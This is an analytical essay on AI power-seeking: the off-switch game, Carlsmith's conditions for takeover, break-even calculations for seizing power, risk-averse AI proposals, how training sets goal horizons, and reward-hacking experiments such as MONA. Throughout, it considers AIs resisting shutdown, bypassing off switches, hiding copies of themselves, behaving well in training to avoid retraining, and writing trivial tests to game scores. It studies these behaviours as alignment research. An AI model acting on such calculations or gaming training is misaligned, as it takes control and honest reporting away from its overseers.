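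On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. The work obviously took much less computing power than a planet could supply, though he has not disclosed the amount, as Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis...*

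Although the proof shows that Minsky's machine would not have needed the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the machine might still have taken it over, because an agent has to decide what to gather before it knows how hard the task is. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). An agent that shared these expectations and cared only about the proof would have had good reason to want more computers. But if seizing more was risky, it would have been sensible to try first with the computers it had.

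Claude was also in a very different position from Minsky's machine. Alpöge had not put it in charge of the world's hardware and told it to find a proof at any cost. He writes that he chose which ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him near the end. Anthropic reported that after Claude attempted the hypothesis unsuccessfully in August, it offered to write up a partial result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. An agent that cared only about a proof probably would not behave that way if it could easily get more resources, but neither episode tested what Claude would do with such an opportunity.

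Häggström discusses the suggestion that the problem was easier than people had expected. Soares replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. For Minsky's example, this means that a hard task may require fewer resources than an agent thinks, but gaining power may also take less effort than the agent's designers think.

The response to the announcement illustrates how people finish checking. Alpöge had released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers verify mathematical arguments. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within about a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several separate programs had checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check on university servers,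 which included running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and found no errors. As Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Bostrom's agent would keep investigating that possibility. The Lean and Mathlib communities instead declared full confidence, and mathematicians, who had other things they wanted to do, turned to working out how the proof works.

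### Easy and ambitious tasks

Fetching coffee and running a company for five years are both tasks that end, but extra resources help much less with the coffee. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of bringing the coffee with its existing resources, and a 99.9% chance if it takes over the building. A research system might have a 5% chance of curing a disease with its present laboratory and a 50% chance with a hundred laboratories. These figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them, because an errand that almost always succeeds leaves little room for improvement, whereas an ambitious project usually fails for lack of time, money or knowledge.

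Ambitious projects also give people more time to interfere. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone shuts an agent down. The chance of a shutdown is then about 45% over five years, but only about one in 860,000 over a five-minute coffee errand. If no successor would do the job as well, the agent running the company has a substantial reason to prevent shutdown, while the coffee robot has almost none.

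Resisting would probably also be self-defeating for the coffee robot, because barricading the kitchen or tampering with the switch could alarm people and lead them to shut it down. If resisting adds even a one in 100,000 chance of failure, that outweighs anything the robot could gain. So the robot has reason to leave the switch alone even if coffee is its only goal. An agent with a five-year project has much more to gain from resisting, so it can accept correspondingly larger risks.

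Most agents will care about more than one thing, and the less such an agent would gain by disempowering people, the less it would have to care about them to do it. Thorstad describes two kinds of serious misalignment that could lead an agent to disempower humanity. *Catastrophic underweighting* means treating some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than the agent should, and *rapid swamping* means valuing some other goal so highly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm. If taking over the building meant disempowering everyone, the coffee robot would do it only if it considered this less bad than losing a hundredth of a cup of coffee. The research system would do it if it considered disempowerment less than 45% as bad as having no cure. That is still a terrible judgement, but an agent that had learned to put curing diseases above nearly everything else could make it.

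Ordinary instructions also carry limits that nobody states. Someone who asks a robot for a coffee usually wants it to pay, take only a few minutes, and come back without the coffee if the machine is broken. Soares agrees that people intend such limits but worries that the broom's score leaves them out. Thorstad replies that we can't assume a superintelligent system would need someone to hard-code its goals so crudely, and GPT-4o's refusal in the cancer scenario supports this.

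The reply is convincing for coffee, where the limits are familiar and almost everyone agrees on them. It is less convincing for the company. People disagree about how hard a manager should lobby politicians or how far a manager should go to keep the owners from selling, so a system that had learned all the unstated limits on human managers would still have a lot of room to gain influence. The limits on seeking power are therefore vaguest for ambitious tasks, which also benefit most from having it.

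### The off-switch game

Writing shutdown into an agent's goal can still leave it with a reason to resist shutdown, or give it a reason to cause it. Mickey could change the broom's score so that, once he presses a button, it gets 1 for being suspended instead of for filling the cauldron. Soares points out that if suspension is easier to achieve than a full cauldron, the broom then has reason to get the button pressed, and if it is harder, to keep Mickey away from it. Adjusting the score so that both cases are always worth the same removes this incentive, but the broom then acts as if nobody will ever press the button. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would approve an update that deleted the code connecting it.

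Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take a different approach, in which the robot wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can choose between three moves:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U;
- tell the human about the plan and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0;
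- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner wants coffee, in which case the plan is worth 1, and a 10% chance that the noise of the machine would wake a sick child, in which case the plan is worth −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the owner always makes the right decision, the owner will stop the plan whenever it would do harm, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because doing so raises the expected value by 0.4.

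Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Good's theorem about free information applies again here, with the human's decision as the information.

The coffee robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer because its owner's decision is evidence about whether its plan serves its goal. Bostrom's paperclip agent is uncertain about whether it has succeeded, but an order to stop is not evidence about how many paperclips there are. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to gather more resources instead. A robot that only wants coffee in a cup, and is unsure whether the machine works, also has no reason to defer.

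The owner must also be a good enough judge. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.3e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 31%. If the robot is 99% sure that the owner wants coffee, the limit falls to about 4%. If it is completely sure, any chance of a mistake makes it bypass the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

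They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative. π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan worth U go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly this probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to the plan's value. If shutdowns were unrelated to the plan's value, π′ would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

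Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which plans are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot becomes less useful when it is made more uncertain than its evidence justifies, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. The loss would therefore be larger for ambitious tasks, which involve many more choices than fetching coffee.

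The result also requires that the robot have no other way to learn what the human wants. If it does, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A robot that learns a person's preferences over several years might also become so sure of them that it has little to gain from being corrected, unless it learns that they can change.

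In the original game, the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have new incentives to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot can tell that the cloud above a stove is steam, but its owner, watching through a camera, takes it for smoke. Given what the camera shows, the owner is rational to switch the robot off, but the robot knows that this is a mistake. An agent that runs a company for five years would often know things its owners don't, so it could have reason to bypass them even if it wanted only what they want.

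## When the incentive is strong enough to act on

An agent with a limited task can have some reason to gain power and still do better by not seeking it, like Thorstad with the bank. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that disempowering humanity has expected benefits for most final goals, but points out that it also has expected downsides, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to attempt it if the downsides are larger. Whether they are larger depends on what the AI would give up, what it would have to do and what would happen if it failed.

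### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith wrote in a 2021 report that highly intelligent agents with problematic goals would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over people. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he writes that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he left it "too amorphous" in some of his own earlier work. Whether an AI would act on an incentive to seek power depends on all its options and everything it cares about, not only on whether some part of its motivation favours power.

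This is a change of emphasis more than a retraction. Carlsmith had already observed in the 2021 report that most people wouldn't spend their lives building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 forerunner of the later essay, he says that criticism from Gallow, Thorstad and others helped show him how much depends on the agent's own weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

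The 2025 essay sets three conditions for an AI to "go rogue", which means seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend. The first is agency. The AI must compare plans by their expected results, act on those plans, stick to them for long enough, and include seizing power among the plans it considers. An ability to plan isn't enough, because a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. An AI might also never consider seizing power, just as most people going out for coffee don't consider conquering the world. Those people would reject the idea if they did consider it. An AI that would accept the idea is much less reassuring, because everyone's safety then depends on the AI continuing to overlook it by mistake.

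The second condition is that the AI cares at least partly about outcomes, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these two conditions, or come close, because a good artificial employee has to plan and get results. He is less sure about the time horizon, though an AI might acquire a long one by accident, for instance by learning to avoid harm, including harm in the distant future.

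The remaining condition is that seizing power must be the AI's best option overall. Here Carlsmith finds the argument "much less clear", even for superintelligent agents. Besides the chance of success, he considers four factors:

- *satisfaction*: how good the best permitted option is by the AI's own standards;
- *ambition*: how much it values the power it would end up with;
- *inhibition*: how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way;
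- *failure aversion*: how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives the employee who could hack her company's payment system even odds of getting away with it. Suppose she values her present life at 60, life on the run with $10 million at 100, and getting caught at 0. The theft is worth 50 to her on average, so she stays at work even if she has no moral objection to stealing. If she disliked her job and valued her present life at 40, she would steal the money unless her objection to lying and stealing counted for at least 10.

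### The break-even chance of success

The same comparison works for any agent that maximises expected utility. The inequality below is an illustration and not Carlsmith's own formula. Let N be the value of the best permitted option, P the value of a successful attempt to seize power, F the value of a failed one, and I the cost the agent attaches to objectionable means. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth pP + (1 − p)F − I. Provided that P is greater than F, this exceeds N when

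p > (N + I − F) / (P − F)

The formula is cruder than Carlsmith's account in two ways. It counts inhibition equally whether the AI succeeds or fails, whereas he attaches it mainly to the successful path. It also assumes that an AI strictly maximises expected value, which he does not.

Suppose two AI systems have bounded tasks, each worth 1 if completed and 0 if not. A robot fetching coffee has a 99% chance of succeeding by permitted means. Another system has until the end of the year to develop a vaccine, and has a 20% chance of doing so in its own laboratory. Either system would be certain to finish its task if it seized power, would have no chance of finishing if it tried and failed, and has no objection to seizing power. The coffee robot should then seize power only if the attempt has more than a 99% chance of success, while the vaccine system needs only a chance above 20%.

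| Situation | N | F | I | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Vaccine | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Vaccine, where a failed attempt still leaves a 15% chance of finishing | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | about 6% |
| Vaccine, where failure is as bad as a vaccine is good | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 60% |
| Vaccine, with some objection to the means | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Coffee, with a slight objection to the means | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 | impossible |

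The third row is the most worrying. If an agent can try to seize power and carry on almost as before when it fails, even a poor chance is worth taking. Catching failed attempts therefore matters, as does preventing successful ones. Carlsmith's employee is in a similar position if she tries to break into the payment system and fails, but nobody notices.

P is 1 in every row, but an agent that gains power may still fail at its task. The disease-curing system described earlier had a 5% chance of success with one laboratory and 50% with a hundred. If seizing power would give it a hundred laboratories, P is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

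The inequality also shows roughly how much the weighting of goals matters. If P stays at 1, F and I stay at 0, and N is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the agents that training might produce, then the share of agents for which an attempt is worthwhile is p. A takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile for a tenth of them, and one with a 99% chance is worthwhile for nearly all. If the agents have only routine errands, with N spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, an attempt is worthwhile for none of them at a 90% chance of success or below, but for nine in ten at 99%. Whether an attempt is worthwhile therefore depends less on the agents' goals as power becomes easier to seize.

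### What inhibition adds

How strong an inhibition must be to hold an agent back depends on the agent's chance of success as well as on what it stands to gain. If the vaccine system were certain to succeed, its objection to the means would have to count for at least 0.8 of a vaccine. With a 50% chance of success, 0.3 would be enough, and with a chance of 20% or lower, it would need no inhibition.

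Developers can therefore rely partly on an AI's good character and partly on security. Carlsmith calls these two approaches *motivation control* and *option control*, and thinks that work on AI safety has focused too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power or harmless whatever it wants. Better security lowers p, so the inhibition that training has to produce doesn't need to be as strong.

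The form of the inhibition matters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith has in mind a rule about the agent's own present action, such as "don't lie", not a wish for the world to contain fewer lies. An agent with the rule might refuse to tell one lie now even if it will end up telling five later. An agent that wanted fewer lies in the world could prevent far more of them if it ran the world, so its dislike of lying would raise P instead of I.

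Following such rules can lead to worse results. An AI told to make money without breaking the law will sometimes make less than one that breaks it, and Carlsmith accepts that strong optimisation for long-term results could put heavy pressure on the rules. The formula leaves out this pressure because it treats I as fixed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes a similar penalty for confronting people and finds that a large enough penalty removes the incentive. Getting an AI to have such a penalty and keep it is the difficult part.

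### Agents with little to lose

An agent can have a strong incentive even with a poor chance of success if its permitted option is nearly worthless to it. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects people to retrain it as soon as they find out. N and F are then both close to 0, so without inhibitions the break-even chance is also close to 0. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay expected most misaligned AIs to be in this position, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

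This seriously weakens the hope that the risk of failure will deter such systems, but it applies much more to open-ended goals than to bounded ones. People usually want the tasks they give an agent done, so the permitted option has some value to an agent that wants the same thing. P also can't exceed the value of finishing a bounded task, whereas an agent that wants a whole universe of paperclips has no such limit within reach.

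One response, a fairly old idea, is to raise N by rewarding AIs for cooperating. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on work by Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined a young AI that could either try to take over the universe, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down, or cooperate for a reward. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, the reward would have to be more than 80% of the universe.

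Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Its main example is an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This utility can never exceed 1 and is already about 0.98 at $394, so the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything. The training would in effect limit an otherwise open-ended desire for resources, whatever the AI wanted them for.

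There is some evidence that such training can work. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles, then testing it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. After training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in 46% to 67% of cases, depending on the method, up from 2.45%. Even with the best method, the model passed up the safe option about a third of the time, and its answers about gambles may not predict what an agent would do with a real opportunity. Payment also can't deter an AI that is more confident it would succeed in taking power than that it would be paid.

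### When takeover is easy

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk depends on something slightly stronger, an AI that could take over very easily and by many different methods. Such an AI has almost no chance of failing, so F no longer matters. It can probably also find a route that its inhibitions allow, so I doesn't matter either. The decision then depends only on whether P is greater than N, by any margin. This fits Tarsney's result that near-absolute power would tempt most agents.

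Ease of success and variety of methods usually go together, but each affects an AI's decision differently. An AI whose only plan is certain to succeed but involves killing people might refuse to carry it out. If it has a hundred unreliable plans, it can pick one it finds acceptable, but it still has to weigh the risk of failure.

Bostrom's examples look strange without this assumption. In one, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check its work and make spares. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance of the AI being shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan unattractive. His parody of Russell's slogan about the coffee robot, "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor", mocks the idea that a robot would need to rule the world to fetch coffee.

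An agent might not take over even if it could do so easily. Someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it as a nuclear wasteland, so P has to be the value of the world the AI would get. An agent may also care about things it can't have while taking over. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and to spend the coming week with their family. If conquering the world takes a month away from home, they will probably stay and be slightly less sure of getting the paperclip. A defender can reply that a powerful enough AI could have both, but that assumes the AI has even more power.

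Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some incentive to take over, but that Soares and Yudkowsky treat takeover as "free" when they conclude that the AI would choose it. His reply seems right about AIs that might fail to take over, but it is much weaker for an AI that can't fail.

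### Whether any AI will be in that position

The main argument for expecting such an AI is that if capabilities rise very quickly, the first superintelligent system could be far ahead of everything that might stop it. Carlsmith finds this "disturbingly plausible". His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break through the best containment available when he wrote.

An AI can also choose when to act. In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that avoids suspicion while it hides copies of itself, builds its own supply chains and makes sure that nobody can shut it down. A 20% chance of success today doesn't protect people if the AI can wait until the chance is 99%. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect it to worry that people will build a rival superintelligence, which might force a young AI to act too early. Waiting also gives people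 more time to detect or retrain it. So some AIs may have to act despite a real risk of failure, and what they would lose by failing still matters to that decision.

Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's. He expects that slightly weaker AIs will already have improved cybersecurity and tested the monitoring, and that competing projects will have strong systems too. He also doesn't think a small lead would grow without limit, as it does in the simplest models of runaway progress, once real-world complications are included.

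*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that an AI too strong for people to punish might still have reason not to take everything. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, plundering them drives them away. If they are trapped, a patient AI does better by taking part of what they produce each year than by ruining them. These arguments make extermination less likely to benefit the AI, but the trapped people have still lost power over their future. The arguments also assume that the AI needs human output, which a superintelligence with its own factories might not.

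In Thompson's model, people are safer when the ruler is patient, whereas *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* concludes that an extremely patient misaligned AI might take the slightest opportunity to seize control. The results differ because Thompson's ruler can expect a steady income if it holds back, while the misaligned AI may lose its whole future if it holds back and people switch it off.

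Using other AIs to keep one AI in check is risky because they might join it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about avoiding a single all-powerful AI, but he thinks we are probably heading for a world where people keep control only if they can restrict what their AIs can do, or if those AIs choose not to take over. To take over jointly, the AIs must also be able to coordinate and must prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people.

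They would also have to share the proceeds. For an AI with an open-ended goal and a permitted option worth 5% of the world, the break-even chance is 5% if it acts alone, but 50% if it must split the world equally with nine others. Sharing makes almost no difference to the vaccine system, because a tenth of the world's resources is far more than it can use. That could make it easy to recruit, but people could also outbid the other AIs just by offering it a better laboratory.

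## Whether training produces goals that end with the task

How far ahead a trained system's goals reach determines whether developers end up with agents like the vaccine system or agents that want as much of the universe as they can get. Training scores a stretch of behaviour and then adjusts the system, so nothing that happens later can affect the adjustment. This gives critics of the power-seeking argument a good reason to expect goals that end with the task, but goals that extend much further into the future can earn exactly the same scores.

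### From a score to a change in the network

A language-model agent starts as a network that has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then changes it over many *episodes*, the stretches of behaviour over which training assigns reward and computes an update. Suppose developers want an agent that repairs software, and they give it a faulty program that orders milk for a shop. One common method works like this:

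1. The agent works on the program by writing text, some of which runs commands. It sees the results and carries on until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit.
2. A grader gives the attempt a number. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, another model or a person.
3. The training algorithm compares this score with the average for several attempts at the same job.
4. It shifts the network's parameters so that the words and commands in above-average attempts become more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

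If the agent makes eight attempts, of which three pass and score 1 and five fail and score 0, the average score is 0.375. Every word in a passing attempt then gets an upward push of 0.625, and every word in a failing one gets a downward push of 0.375. The algorithm doesn't distinguish the words that mattered from the rest, so if a passing attempt began with a joke, the joke gets the same push as the repair. But over thousands of episodes, jokes turn up in failures as well as successes, so their pushes roughly cancel. The commands that find the bug turn up mostly in successes, so they get a net upward push. Researchers call the problem of working out which steps deserve the score *credit assignment*.

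Now suppose that the repaired program will order 10,000 quarts by mistake next January. By then the tests will have finished and the algorithm will have made its update, so this repair was reinforced as strongly as one that works forever. Benefits that arrive after the update don't count either. An agent that used part of the episode to hide a copy of itself on another server would earn no reward for it, and would probably score a little worse because of the wasted effort.

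### Where an episode really ends

Developers can easily misjudge how long after an action its consequences still affect the score. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, the unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess, from the *incentivised episode*, the period over which training actually penalises a system for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, but it can be as short as ten minutes.

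Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses once a day, with each day treated as one episode, between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. Always giving would earn the agent 10 a day, compared with 1 for always taking. But today's choice can't change what yesterday's agent gave, so taking adds 1 to today's score and giving adds nothing. An algorithm that reinforces each day's choice according to that day's score therefore teaches the agent to take. Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020 and found that basic policy-gradient training, which works this way, does teach them to take.

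Agents trained with another method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give. In one set of five agents, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored all reward from later days. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. When an agent takes for several days in a row, its estimate for taking falls towards 1, but its estimate for giving can stay near 10 because it was formed on days when the previous day's gift was arriving. The agent then goes back to giving.

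Selection between agents can also lengthen the episode. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for it. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates themselves. Still, someone has to check the particular training process before relying on the claim that it exerts no direct pull towards goals that outlast the task.

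### Why goals might stop with the task

Where the claim does hold, a goal that reaches past the episode at best gives the model no advantage in training. Carlsmith imagines training a model to solve maths problems in five minutes each. A model that wants the problem solved *eventually* might spend its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve it sometime in the next century. It would get no marks, and training would make it less likely to write such letters.

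Critics can add that most training tasks are short. If gaining power takes longer than the episode, the agent never practises it, so no update can reinforce it.

Training to follow instructions also favours an agent that adopts each user's aim at the start of a job and drops it at the end, because instructions change. One user asks for a program that orders more milk, and the next wants one that orders less. An agent that still cared about the first job would do the second one worse.

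Before reinforcement learning begins, the network has also been trained on many descriptions of people who do a job, send the bill and go home, so it already has the concept of a finished task. In a 2025 essay on how training selects motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris observe that current models' behaviour still seems to owe a good deal to this pretraining, even after reinforcement learning. Developers also train models on documents describing the behaviour they want, which may give the intended goals an early advantage.

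The point about pretraining is probably the strongest of these, because it gives a positive reason to expect a particular kind of goal, whereas the others mostly give reasons not to expect the opposite. Pretraining makes it easy for a model to learn to stop when the job is done, but it also makes several other things easy to learn, since pretraining text also describes people who devote their lives to a cause and machines in novels that take over the world.

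### How a longer goal survives training

Carlsmith replies to the critics that training can fail to encourage long-range goals without discouraging them. Suppose an agent trains in ten-minute episodes on collecting gold coins. "Get coins in these ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" lead to the same behaviour if the agent never has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. Both goals then earn full reward, so training updates don't favour either. Similarly, evolution has never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

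Carlsmith also suspects that goals have no time limit by default. The goal "solve the problem I've been given" includes no deadline, so a model that has only ever had five minutes per problem could still care whether someone solves it afterwards, just as a person who runs out of time in an exam may keep wondering about the answer. A model that does learn a limit might learn it in units other than time, such as 100 clicks, which can take a minute or a month depending on how quickly the user replies.

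An obvious remedy is to give the agent the missing choice between taking 5 coins now and leaving them to have 50 next week. An agent that cares about all time leaves the coins and scores 0 for the episode, and training weakens whatever made it wait. Carlsmith counts this as a real reason for optimism, on the condition that the agent doesn't understand that it is in training. An agent that does understand can take the 5 coins because it expects that otherwise the developers will change its goal and it will collect far fewer coins over all time. Training then reinforces the agent because it behaves perfectly, even though its goal is wrong.

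Carlsmith is unsure whether training could turn a short-term goal into a long-term one because the long-term goal would make the agent perform better. Each update makes only a tiny change, and every step would have to improve the score. He compares this to changing a man who mostly wants to spend the evening with his family. It is hard to see how a series of tiny adjustments to his brain could make him care mainly about the far future while improving his performance at every stage. But intuitions about what small steps can't achieve have often been wrong, as when people doubted that eyes could evolve.

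Some writers expect long-term goals to arise differently, when a capable agent reflects on its various drives and concludes that it really wants, for example, as many coins as possible, forever. A few people have arrived at very long-term goals in roughly this way. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the analogy between people and AI systems, since many reflective people decide to care about the short term.

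This shows that long-range goals can survive training, but not that they are likely. The scores don't favour such goals, as the critics say, but they may not remove them either, as Carlsmith says. When two goals earn the same score, which one the system ends up with depends on something other than the score.

### Which motivations gain influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) aims to describe that contest in general terms. It treats a trained system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that make some actions more likely in some situations. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result, so a coin-seeking motivation favours actions it predicts will yield coins.

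One way to predict how a motivation will fare in training is to trace a chain of causes. The agent's actions lead to passed tests and approval from a grading model, which lead to reward. Reward gives the motivation behind those actions influence over how the finished system behaves, and that influence has consequences in the world, such as more paperclips. An agent can be motivated to pursue any link in the chain, and the motivation does well if pursuing that link also produces reward.

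The middle column below supposes an able agent and a grader that makes some mistakes.

| What the agent wants | How it scores in training | How far the goal reaches |
|---|---|---|
| To do the task as the developers meant it | Below the maximum, because cheating sometimes pays | Usually to the end of the task |
| To follow instructions | Below the maximum, wherever disobedience scores higher | As far as the instructions do |
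| A high score | The maximum | Until the score is in |
| Influence over how the finished system behaves | The maximum, unless a high score would give it away | As long as the system is in use |
| Something in the distant future, such as paperclips | The maximum, if it sees that scoring well keeps it in use | No limit |
| Many separate things, each in its own kind of situation | The maximum, if the mixture covers every kind of training task | Mixed |

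Awkwardly, the goals developers want are in the first two rows. If the grader is imperfect, an agent that does what developers meant will score slightly lower than one that does whatever scores best. Training could still produce the intended goals, because a motivation's starting strength matters as well as its score. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the starting strength to the prior in Bayesian inference and the score to the evidence.

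In a crude model, each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence by its average score. Wanting to do the task properly starts out 1,000 times as influential as wanting a high score, but it scores only 0.9 on average because one test in ten rewards cheating. The high-score motivation scores 1 and overtakes it after 66 rounds, or after 688 if only one test in a hundred rewards cheating. The paperclip motivation also scores 1, so its influence relative to the high-score motivation never changes, however long training lasts. Better grading therefore keeps the intended goals ahead for longer, but it doesn't favour short-range unintended goals over long-range ones.

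In real training, an agent can't be rewarded for a cheat it never tries, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without discovering cheats that would have increased their reward. They don't expect training to select motivations perfectly, even in dangerously capable systems.

For the ties, they survey considerations on both sides. Counting the possible aims favours long-range ones, subject to the usual objections to counting. Speed favours short-range aims, since an agent that simply wants a high score can skip reasoning about how the score serves a later goal. Disuse might favour them too, because an agent with a long-range aim that only ever pursues reward in training may lose the ability to want anything else. Mixtures of narrow habits are quicker still, but they fail in situations that none of the habits cover, and training then strengthens something more general.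 If developers use only a few kinds of grader, though, a small set of habits may be enough.

Developers test AI systems before deploying them and try again if they find a problem. For example, they can credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward accepts and reveals its motivation, while an agent with a long-range aim declines because it wants to stay in use. Such tests remove some bad motivations but, if developers can't detect the rest, leave the best-hidden ones.

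*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, concedes that the original did not address the important question of how a capable system's motivations might change when it reflects on them. The model also doesn't determine which row of the table a real system belongs in, so finding out requires experiments.

### What experiments have found

Early work on goal misgeneralisation, such as the CoinRun experiment, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. But this work provided little evidence about how far into the future learned goals extend. The wrong goal in CoinRun was to run to the end of the level, which is a goal that ends with the task.

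A more direct test is to vary only how far back credit for a reward extends to earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA*, a study of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by means that the designers would reject if they understood them. Some hacks take several steps, where an early step looks harmless but lets a later one raise the score.

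Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each step according to the reward for that step plus the (possibly discounted) rewards for all later ones. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, counts only the reward for the step itself. So the agent can still learn tasks that require planning, an overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future. The overseer must judge each step before seeing how it turns out.

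In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and that the program scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, which is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither.

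Over ten runs with different random seeds, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, such as tests where the right answer was always the same. It scored well on its own tests but badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but much better on the held-back ones. Both agents had the same grader and both tried this hack during training, but only ordinary training rewarded it.

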